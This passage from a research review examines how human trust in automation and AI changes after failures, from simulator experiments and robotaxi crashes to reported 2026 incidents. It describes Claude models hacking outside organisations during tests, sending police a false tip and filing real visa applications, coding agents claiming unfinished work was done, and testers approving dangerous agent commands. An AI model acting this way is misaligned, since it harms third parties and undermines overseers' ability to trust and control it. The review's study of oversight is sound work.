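*Misuse of automation* is an earlier account of the experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system. Its evidence is stronger for some steps of this process than for others.

Students' trust rose while the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but their checking did not measurably fall from one half-hour block to the next, even among those who had seen no failure. A longer run of successes also didn't make students significantly more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The table shows how many accepted one at the end of the session.

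| Earlier experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Students who saw 20 correct diagnoses and no failure made half as many commission errors as those who saw only five, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. They should have done worst if every success had made students more complacent. Complacency depended on whether a student had ever seen the aid fail. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that both loops affected complacency, but their evidence that failures make people check more is much stronger than their evidence that successes make people check less.

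Two hours may also be too short for carelessness to develop. The students had practised for hours, and the researchers had warned them that the aid was imperfect and told them to always check it. An engineer who has approved an agent's changes every day for a year, with other work waiting, has had more time and more reason to become careless. A slow decline in checking at work is plausible, but this experiment does not demonstrate it.

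The students may also have become less attentive while still opening as many readings. That would fit the four who looked at all the evidence against the wrong diagnosis without taking it in. One other student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, accepted its diagnosis anyway and could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall everything they had checked.

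All of the aid's errors in this experiment soon came to light, because the capsule's alarm stayed red after a wrong repair. The students who had seen only correct diagnoses are the closest equivalent to operators whose system errs silently, since both groups had seen only apparent successes. These students accepted the wrong diagnosis more than four times as often as students who had seen an early failure.

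### Training with deliberate failures

If people check more after they see a failure, trainers can deliberately expose them to one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with a similar life-support simulation. Reichenbach and colleagues report that operators who had met failures of the aid in training were less complacent when they worked with it later. The early failure in the 2010 experiment had a similar effect. All 88 students had received the same warning that the aid could fail, so seeing it fail was evidently more effective than the warning alone.

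The extra checking does not prevent every commission error. In the 2008 experiment and two related ones, between 20% and 75% of participants followed the aid when it unexpectedly gave a wrong diagnosis. Up to half of them had opened every reading needed to detect the error. Training that makes operators open more readings can prevent mistakes caused by skipping them, but it may do little for operators who look at the right reading without taking it in.

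We also don't know how long the benefit lasts. In the 2010 experiment, two students made a commission error despite an early failure. Both had seen 20 correct diagnoses since that failure, and nobody who had seen only five made this error. The effect may have been wearing off, but two people are too few to tell.

Operators may also learn to look only for the kind of failure they saw in training. An engineer who has practised on changes that crash the shop knows the agent can be wrong, but may not think to look for changes that leave the shop running and store the wrong amounts.

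### What should a late discovery change?

A late discovery casts doubt on the system, on the checks that missed the error and on the people responsible for them. The method used earlier can quantify the first two doubts. Suppose the engineer again starts with an estimated error rate of 2% for the agent, or Beta(2,98), and an estimated catch rate of 90% for the review, or Beta(9,1). The next 100 changes all seem correct, but an audit later finds that eight were wrong, for unrelated reasons.

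| Engineer's beliefs | Agent's error rate | Review's failure rate | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0% | 10% | 0.20% |
| After 100 apparent successes | 1.0% | 10% | 0.10% |
| After the audit | 5.0% | 50% | 2.5% |

If the engineer had learned of each error on the day it happened, expected harm would have risen in steps from 0.20% to the same 2.5%. Because the audit reveals all the errors at once, expected harm jumps 25-fold. The engineer has to count eight failures and also take back the confidence gained when they looked like successes. A sharp fall in trust after a late discovery is therefore not necessarily an overreaction. Trust in the review should fall as much as trust in the agent, since both estimates have risen fivefold.

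The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more reason there is to doubt the checks that should have found it. Suppose the shop runs a weekly check, and the engineer believes there is a 10% chance that it can't find this kind of error at all. Otherwise, they expect it to find such an error half the time. If the error survives eight weekly checks before an audit finds it, the engineer should be about 97% sure that the check can't find it, because a working check would miss it eight times in a row only once in 256 cases. After one missed check, the engineer should have been only about 18% sure.

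As under the NRC's rule for silent failures, a longer delay also leaves more old work in doubt.

Doubts about the people in charge depend on whether they were slow to find the error or slow to disclose it. If a company takes six months to find an error and reports it a day later, it may not have looked hard enough or in the right place. It needs better monitoring, but its customers have little reason to doubt its honesty. If it finds the error in a day and reports it six months later, its monitoring may be excellent, but it may have been reluctant to tell anyone, and customers have good reason to wonder what else it hasn't told them.

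This describes only how far trust should move. We can't tell from the automation experiments described so far whether a longer delay in detecting the system's failures makes operators lose more trust or regain it more slowly, because participants learned of them almost at once.

### Delays in Anthropic's 2026 incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed several actions its models had taken in tests that its staff had not noticed at the time. The published dates roughly separate the two delays, but none of these accounts measured how anyone's trust changed. In the table, disclosure means telling the affected agency for the police and visa cases, and a public announcement for the test incidents.

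| Incident | Happened | Found | Disclosed | Detection delay | Disclosure delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| First visa application | May | Late September | 8 October | 4–5 months | 1–2½ weeks |
| 19 more visa applications | August | Late September | 8 October | 3–9 weeks | 1–2½ weeks |
| Earliest of three test incidents | April | 23–30 July | 30 July | 3–4 months | Up to a week |
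| Fourth test incident | January | August | 9 September | 6–8 months | 1–6 weeks |

The police case has the most exact dates. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detecting it took eight times as long as reporting it, so even if Anthropic had told the police on the day it found the tip, they would have waited 72 days instead of 81. (Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The two sides also met that day, which may explain the difference.)

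The police system had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the murder investigators. By the definitions used here, the tip was probably both a caught error and a silent one, because the spam filter stopped it but neither the police nor Anthropic knew that an AI had made an error. Officials have not explained why the filter rejected the tip, so chance may have played a part. Either way, the harmless outcome is not evidence that Anthropic's own monitoring worked.

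In the visa case, late detection allowed the error to happen again. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model submitted one visa application to the US State Department in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to be filling out a practice copy of the form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications, but if Anthropic had found the first one within two months, it could have tried to prevent the other 19.

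The length of the delay also depends on whether we measure it for each application or for the underlying fault. Anthropic found 19 of the 20 applications within about nine weeks. But if they all came from one fault, that fault went unnoticed for at least about four months. An average across applications would not show this, because most of them came late.

Curi and colleagues report that after these disclosures, a White House task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Faster notification alone would not have prevented the August applications, because Anthropic did not yet know about the May application.

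### When a search finds more than expected

In the test incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organisations in the first disclosure had not noticed anything. So for several weeks or months, neither these organisations nor the company running the tests knew what had happened.

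According to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic began the review that found these incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Casar (2026) argued that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar was pressing the company to release its logs and was not neutral, but the dates suggest that the incidents would have gone unnoticed for longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

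Any list of detection delays makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out the errors that nobody has found yet. Some of those will turn out to have the longest delays, and a company that never searched for errors would have no delays to list.

Anthropic's first search also missed the incident from January, because it didn't include the relevant transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts in July but overlooked a further set from tests that had also had internet access. Its staff came across this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found the incident. A search that was better at spotting problems in the transcripts it scanned would still have missed it.

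The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If we assume every detection rate was equally likely beforehand, finding all four known incidents gives an estimated rate of about 83% (5/6). But Anthropic already knew about these incidents and could have designed the search with them in mind. Claude may also miss the same things when reviewing as it does when acting. Incidents unknown to the people designing the search would be a better test.

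The false tip and the visa applications came to light later in September, within weeks of the wider search's result. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates them as much less severe than the four earlier incidents, so they are consistent with that result, but they show that there was still more to find.

The new discoveries also don't show that the models were getting worse. The incidents happened between January and August, but Anthropic announced them all between July and October. A plot by date of disclosure would show a sudden cluster in the summer and autumn, much of which came from people searching harder. To judge whether a system is getting worse, we need to date its errors by when they happened and allow for how thoroughly people searched each period.

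Even the date of discovery can be unclear. According to Casar, OpenAI acknowledged in its report on its own incident that an internal team had seen unauthorised communication by the models in late May, about eight weeks before the company's disclosure, but that nobody had escalated it. The company had not recognised what the behaviour meant. If we date discovery from the first observation, the detection delay is shorter and the disclosure delay longer than if we date it from when somebody understood the problem. A company that wants to appear prompt has a reason to prefer the later date.

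### Answers that quietly get worse

Output can also get worse without any single mistake for an operator to find. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026, after criticism, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns. Until then it had been quietly downgrading certain requests to its most capable model. This was deliberate, not a silent error, but a user who didn't know about it was in much the same position as an operator whose system has developed a hidden fault. The user could mistake a weaker answer for the model's best, or conclude that the model was bad at the task.

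Suppose a model gets 5% of ordinary requests and 20% of downgraded ones wrong, and one request in ten is downgraded. The overall error rate is then 6.5%, which is only one or two more errors per 100 answers than with no downgrading, too few for the user to notice. A user who did measure the 6.5% correctly would still trust the model slightly too little on ordinary requests and far too much on downgraded ones. If the company marks the downgraded answers, the user can count errors separately for each kind.

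## How do public failures change trust among people who were not there?

People who have only read about a model can't count its mistakes to check whether it has got worse, as a user can, because the news covers its failures and seldom the days when it works. This affects both how far their trust falls after a public failure and what could restore it.

### What a crash report leaves out

Suppose a newspaper reports that a robotaxi has hit a cyclist. The report may not say how many trips the company's cars have made, but one crash in 10,000 trips is a rate 100 times as high as one in a million. If the company then doubles its fleet and its cars drive as safely as before, crash reports will roughly double, and readers who judge by headlines will think the cars have become more dangerous.

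People with no experience of a system also have good reason to react more strongly to a failure than operators do, because operators base their estimate of its reliability on a long record, and a single failure hardly changes that estimate.

Reports of failures often focus on blame, which is not the same as distrust. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about invented car accidents. They blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and more severe accidents increased the blame. In other experiments, however, consumers forgave algorithms used in marketing more readily than they forgave humans, according to *When Algorithms Go Bad* (American Marketing Association, 2021).

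We can infer little about trust from these results, because people can excuse a machine for accidental harm and still expect it to fail again. Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues showed 147 people an animation of an accident involving a self-driving car. Adding a humanoid robot or changing its conversational style had no direct effect on trust, but may have affected blame.

### Surveys around the Uber death

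On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A survey of attitudes to self-driving cars was already under way. In *Automated Vehicle Failure*, Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 1,409 US adults, collected from about two weeks before the crash until the end of April. Trust, acceptance, general impressions and perceived safety all fell significantly after the crash. All but perceived safety returned to their earlier levels in about a month.

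Uber had suspended its tests, so this recovery, unlike an operator's, did not come from watching the cars improve. People were probably just thinking about the crash less. The survey also compared people who answered at different times, so it shows that later respondents were as trusting as the earliest ones, not that anyone regained lost trust.

In surveys by AAA, the US motoring association, the share of US drivers too afraid to ride in a driverless car fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). IndustryWeek's *Fear of Robot Rides Rises Following High-Profile Roadway Deaths* reports that it had risen to 73% by April 2018. Among adults aged 20 to 37, it had risen from 49% to 64%. This looks like a longer effect, but fear of riding is closest to perceived safety, the one measure that had not recovered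 in Tapiro and colleagues' survey. The Uber crash may also not explain the whole rise, because a driver died in March in a Tesla running on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

An earlier Tesla death had less effect. After news of it broke in June 2016, interest in self-driving cars was about three percentage points lower in a survey of more than 1,500 Americans than in one taken six weeks before, according to Insurance Journal's *Effect of Tesla Crash on Public Views of Driverless Cars* (2016). Sampling error alone could produce that difference if the earlier survey was about as large. Awareness of the technology rose by about ten points, so some respondents may have been forming a first opinion rather than losing trust. Another survey that July found no significant change in opinion over the previous year (Fortune, 2016).

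The public reacted to the Uber death long before investigators had explained it. In November 2019, 20 months after the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the car's safety driver had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. A company with its own test drivers could learn as much about complacency from these findings as about the car. It is not known whether test drivers themselves drew that lesson. Tapiro and colleagues compared respondents by age, gender, education, home and usual means of transport, but not by whether they worked with automated vehicles.

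### Does one failure count against every AI?

News of one failure can lower trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. Participants learned that a government algorithm or employee had failed, in some studies from real news articles, and then judged whether a different algorithm or person would fail too. They generalised more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. Longoni and colleagues suggest that this is because people see algorithms as much more alike than humans are. In practice, governments use systems from many different suppliers.

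Manoli and colleagues only partly reproduced this difference. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant that either did its job or deliberately installed malware as an excuse for falling behind. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely the assistant and others of its kind were to act immorally. The table shows how much higher these ratings were after the sabotage.

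| Who installed the malware | Rise for that assistant | Rise for such assistants in general |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Human | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Across both kinds of assistant, the sabotage had a fairly large effect on ratings of the group (partial η² = 0.13, or about 13% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors). The effect seems to have been larger when the assistant was a chatbot, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

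A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about "AIs, in general" or "humans, in general". This time, an AI assistant's misconduct worsened moral judgements of AIs in general, but a human assistant's misconduct did not have the same effect for humans. This difference may depend on how broad a group people are judging. Both experiments measured moral judgements after deliberate sabotage, which may spread differently from distrust after an honest mistake.

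Direct experience with one AI system can also affect people's willingness to use others. In a study reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks. When one performed poorly, they became less willing to use the others, even though these were unrelated. The participants' situation was closer to an operator's than that of someone who reads about a failure in the news.

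It is reasonable for some distrust to spread between systems that share a cause of failure. Suppose the engineer at the online shop believes the shop's agent gets 2% of tasks wrong, represented as Beta(2,98), and reads about an error by another company's agent. If both agents run on the same model and do the same work, the engineer might count the error in full, raising the estimate to 2.97%. If the agents have little in common, the engineer might count it as a tenth of an error, raising the estimate only to 2.1%. The other agent's successes should be discounted by the same amount, but the engineer is unlikely to read about those.

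### Cruise's crash and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

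Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

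A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting. Staff had tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they might have missed. The firm did not conclude that Cruise had set out to deceive the officials, but criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for sending incomplete crash reports to the federal road-safety agency, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report.

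The crash damaged trust in Cruise's cars, 950 of which the company recalled in November to correct the software, while the omission damaged trust in every report Cruise had made. Suppose a company reports ten serious incidents in a million trips. One more crash raises the count by 10%, to 11. If officials instead come to believe that the company reports only half of its serious incidents, their estimate doubles to 20.

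Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had merely forgotten to send the missing footage, because the footage showed a much worse failure than officials had first understood. The fact that the DMV let the cars keep running for three weeks after the crash therefore doesn't establish that concealment did Cruise more damage than the crash itself.

The effect on the wider public is harder to find. In AAA's yearly surveys, 68% of US drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, and 66% said so in early 2024. A yearly survey would miss a drop that lasted a month, like the one after the Uber death. Because the suspension came 22 days after the crash, even a monthly survey could hardly have separated their effects.

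### Does it help to confess first?

Experiments can hold a failure constant and vary how it comes to light. Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people reveal their own bad news before somebody else does. In 1993 Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that mock jurors were more lenient towards the side that revealed its own damaging evidence. In 2005 Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people rated a company more credible if it disclosed a crisis itself, and that those who found it more credible saw the crisis as less severe.

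The advantage disappeared in a 2003 experiment by Dolnik, Case and Williams when the opposing lawyer told the mock jurors that the other side was using a tactic on them. A company's critics could tell the public the same thing about the company.

The evidence from hospitals is also mixed. In 2004 Mazor and colleagues asked 958 members of a US health plan to imagine that they had suffered a medical error. Participants trusted the doctor more if the doctor fully disclosed the error. But in 2009 Wu and colleagues showed 200 volunteers videos of doctors disclosing errors, and varied whether the doctor apologised and accepted responsibility. These variations made no significant difference to ratings, although 81% of viewers who perceived an apology or an acceptance of responsibility trusted the doctor, against 38% of the others. Viewers who already liked the doctor may have been more likely to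 perceive an apology.

Research in real hospitals has measured legal claims more than trust. Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 on the University of Michigan's health system, which had begun telling patients about errors and offering compensation. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell 65%. The study had no control group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time.

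In the crisis and medical experiments, participants knew about the failure whether or not the company or doctor had admitted it. The experiments therefore compared disclosure with failed concealment, while an organisation deciding whether to disclose may hope that nobody will ever find out. If disclosure lowers trust by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20, hiding the failure reduces trust less on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%.

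A company that promptly admits a failure gives people a reason to believe its next report, but the admission, like a robot's apology, is no evidence that the system works any better.

### Public opinion after the 2026 disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the news led to many reviews and disclosures. Opinion polls suggest people have become more negative about AI, but can't show how much these incidents contributed.

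Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Public failures may not fully explain these changes, since many other things happened between the surveys. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) links the public mood to data centres and fears about jobs, among other causes. In the survey it describes, about 70% of young Americans distrusted the heads of OpenAI and Meta, slightly below the figure for Anthropic's head. That could reflect distrust spreading between companies or a dislike of the whole industry.

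Using AI seems to make little difference to whether people worry about it. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans. Not all daily users are operators, though, and people can worry about AI in general while trusting the system they use at work.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July, finishing two days before OpenAI disclosed its incident. Asking the same people the same questions again may allow a better comparison of views before and after the disclosure, although other news would still complicate the result.

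### When the first explanation is wrong

Anthropic's accounts of its own test incidents changed within six weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in how the models themselves behave). The tests had an internet connection they should not have had. The models had been told there was no connection and supposedly mistook real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic said the post reflected its current understanding.

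The evidence for what the models believed came largely from their written reasoning. On 10 August, Casar and other members of Congress asked why this evidence was enough, given that Anthropic's own research had found such reasoning an unreliable guide to what drives a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, named two alignment problems alongside the security failure. The full revision followed on 9 September. The table compares the first and last accounts.

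| Question | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Mainly the test set-up | The set-up, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Did Claude Mythos 5 think its targets were simulated? | Yes | It said so, but clearer signs that they were real did not meaningfully change its behaviour |
| Why did a research model stop its attack? | It realised the target was real | It did realise this, but stopping may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns |
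| How many incidents were there? | Three | Four |

One of the July report's reasons for "cautious optimism" was the research model's decision to stop. If the model stopped by luck, Anthropic had mistaken something like a near-miss for a sign of safety.

Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. How the revision affected anyone's trust is unknown, but it should have lowered trust in the models, because the new explanation reflects worse on them, and in Anthropic's first explanations, because the corrections were unfavourable to the company. With only this one case to go on, someone who began with no view would, by the counting method used earlier, put the chance that Anthropic's next first account is also too favourable at 67%. The company did publish the correction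 itself, which is a reason to take its later accounts more seriously, although Congress had asked the awkward question a month earlier.

A correction may not undo the first impression. In a 1994 study by Johnson and Seifert, people read about a warehouse fire and then learned that an early report about its cause was wrong. Many kept using the discredited cause to explain the fire, though less so when the correction gave another cause. Anthropic's revision gave another cause, but readers had to notice it. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described the two faults in the models' reasoning but still called the incidents a problem in the supply chain for AI tests "rather than four independent model failures". A reader could easily have finished the article believing the July explanation.

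An incomplete account is less misleading when the company says what it left out. In October, when Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions, it withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved. It said this was to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organisations' systems, and that they had asked for it. Readers could therefore allow for the missing information, unlike the officials who saw Cruise's video.

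Readers still need an outside reviewer to check what a company leaves out, and that reviewer's independence may be limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known it existed.

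## Do the findings hold for language models and AI agents?

Most trust experiments described so far used simulated factories, cars, robots or simple decision aids. Language models differ in ways that could change how operators revise their trust. Their errors are often fluent and hard to spot. They can fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones, and they explain and apologise for their mistakes. An AI agent may also take many steps after a single approval. Because AI companies replace their models every few months, operators may learn little about the current version from an old incident.

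### An assistant that keeps getting things wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth concerned either a question the student had been unsure about or one they had confidently got right, and the assistant always argued against the student's answer. Some students learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.

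| Assistant's first four answers | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident, with feedback | Confident, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | Not tested | Not tested |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned that the assistant had been wrong four times relied on it less, much as people in the older experiments did after a visible failure. Without feedback, they followed it about as often as if it had been right. (The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.)

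Even with feedback, the unsure students relied on the assistant too much. If an assistant has answered all four previous questions wrong, the counting method with no prior information gives a 17% chance that its next answer is right. The sensible response on a two-choice question is then to pick the other answer, but 61% adopted the assistant's.

Students' ratings and behaviour changed together only when they had feedback. Students with feedback rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 and the always-right assistant's at 4.1. Students without feedback noticed some of the errors. They rated how often the assistant was wrong at 4.0 after four wrong answers and 3.0 after four right ones, but their behaviour in the fifth conversation did not change.

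People already relied heavily on the assistant in the first conversation, before it had a track record. In a fourth experiment, people adopted an AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time, which is further evidence against a general dislike of algorithms.

The researchers instructed the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as possible even when arguing for a falsehood, so people may rely less on a model that makes ordinary mistakes. The contrast between feedback and no feedback is more likely than the percentages to hold for such a model, because Jones and colleagues confirmed it in an experiment that assigned feedback at random.

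### Errors that sound right

Operators are worst at spotting an AI's errors on questions they are unsure about, which is where they most need help. In the first conversation, about a question the students felt sure of, they adopted the assistant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they were unsure about, right and wrong answers persuaded them about equally.

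Programmers described similar difficulties in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 people who use AI coding agents. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Such a claim can turn an otherwise visible failure into a silent error.

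Experts can also follow wrong advice on subjects they know well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The suggestions did not come from a language model, and the review found no direct test of whether fluent text makes the problem worse.

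When clinicians do notice errors, they can overreact. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make mistakes, even though it was performing within the expected range. Ordinary users of language models vary more. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that made-up answers had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight drop and 31% a large one. Some in the last group had apparently not known that models make things up until they saw an example in the survey.

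### Easy tasks and hard ones

People use a system's performance on tasks they understand to judge it on tasks they don't. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, showed 300 people a simulated AI's attempts to name shapes or animals, half of which were familiar and half obscure. Participants' odds of accepting its answer about an obscure item were about 1.6 times as high if it had just named a familiar one correctly.

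This habit worked for them because the AI's accuracy on familiar items was correlated with its accuracy on obscure ones. A language model's abilities are less even, so the same habit could lead people to trust it too much or too little.

It is unclear whether programmers judge agents task by task. Wu and colleagues asked programmers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between programmers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between activities explained only 2%. Some programmers evidently trust agents more than others do in general. But some of the remaining 70% could come from programmers making sound judgments based on their own experience, such as giving an agent freedom only in the activities where it has done well for them.

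### When the model explains itself

Robots usually apologize with a fixed message, whereas a language model can write an apology to suit the mistake. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, and people generally preferred the explanatory ones. As in the robot experiments, every participant received an apology. The study also measured which apology people preferred, not whether they checked the chatbot's next answer.

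In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. Jones and colleagues also compared talking with an assistant to seeing only its answer. After four errors that the students knew about, 21% of confident students still gave in to the assistant in conversation, compared with 6% when they saw only its answer.

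An explanation of a past mistake may restore trust in the same way, whether or not the explanation is correct. If an agent writes that it confused two tables with similar names, an engineer who accepts this without testing it learns little about what caused the error. The engineer can test the explanation by renaming one of the tables and seeing whether the error comes back.

People also struggle to work out why a model was wrong. Students who received feedback rated honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong assistant's behavior. The cause matters because past honest errors are a reasonable guide to future ones, while a system that misleads on purpose may behave well until the stakes are high.

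### One approval, many steps

If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong and the errors are independent, a 10-step task has about a 10% chance of containing an error, a 50-step task about 40%, and a 100-step task about 63%. An engineer who hands over longer tasks will therefore see more of them fail, and may conclude that the agent has got worse even though its error rate per step hasn't changed.

Asking for approval at every step helps only if somebody reads the requests. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. Review was weak from the start, with about 83% of the dangerous commands getting through early in a session. Refusals then fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which looks like growing complacency. The testers were not working on their own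 projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on their own live system.

Anthropic ran the test to support its case for an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the check's. Putting a human approver behind the automatic check would therefore add less protection than you would expect from their separate catch rates.

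Users pay more attention to plans than to commands. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. This fits Wu and colleagues' survey, in which 65% of programmers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run something risky. Plan approval may help catch misunderstandings, but it can't stop a bad command that the agent generates later.

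### Do users check more after an incident?

In the older experiments, people who had seen an automated aid fail checked it more. But in Wu and colleagues' study, programmers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were less careful. Seventy percent of them often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of no such problem. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

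This does not show that incidents make people careless. Programmers who approve without looking probably have more incidents to know about. Others may only have read about an incident, which is more like hearing of a public failure than seeing their own agent go wrong. The survey also measured everything only once. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 responses, many because they arrived suspiciously fast.

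According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the Anthropic study of experienced users mentioned earlier, usage records show that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Growing trust is one explanation, but The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of Anthropic's report, notes that the agent asked for approval by default, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves. These figures don't show whether the same person approves less after an incident.

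Settings can also keep reliance unchanged when trust falls. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A user who has done this and then loses trust in the agent after an incident will rely on it as much as before until they find the setting and reverse it.

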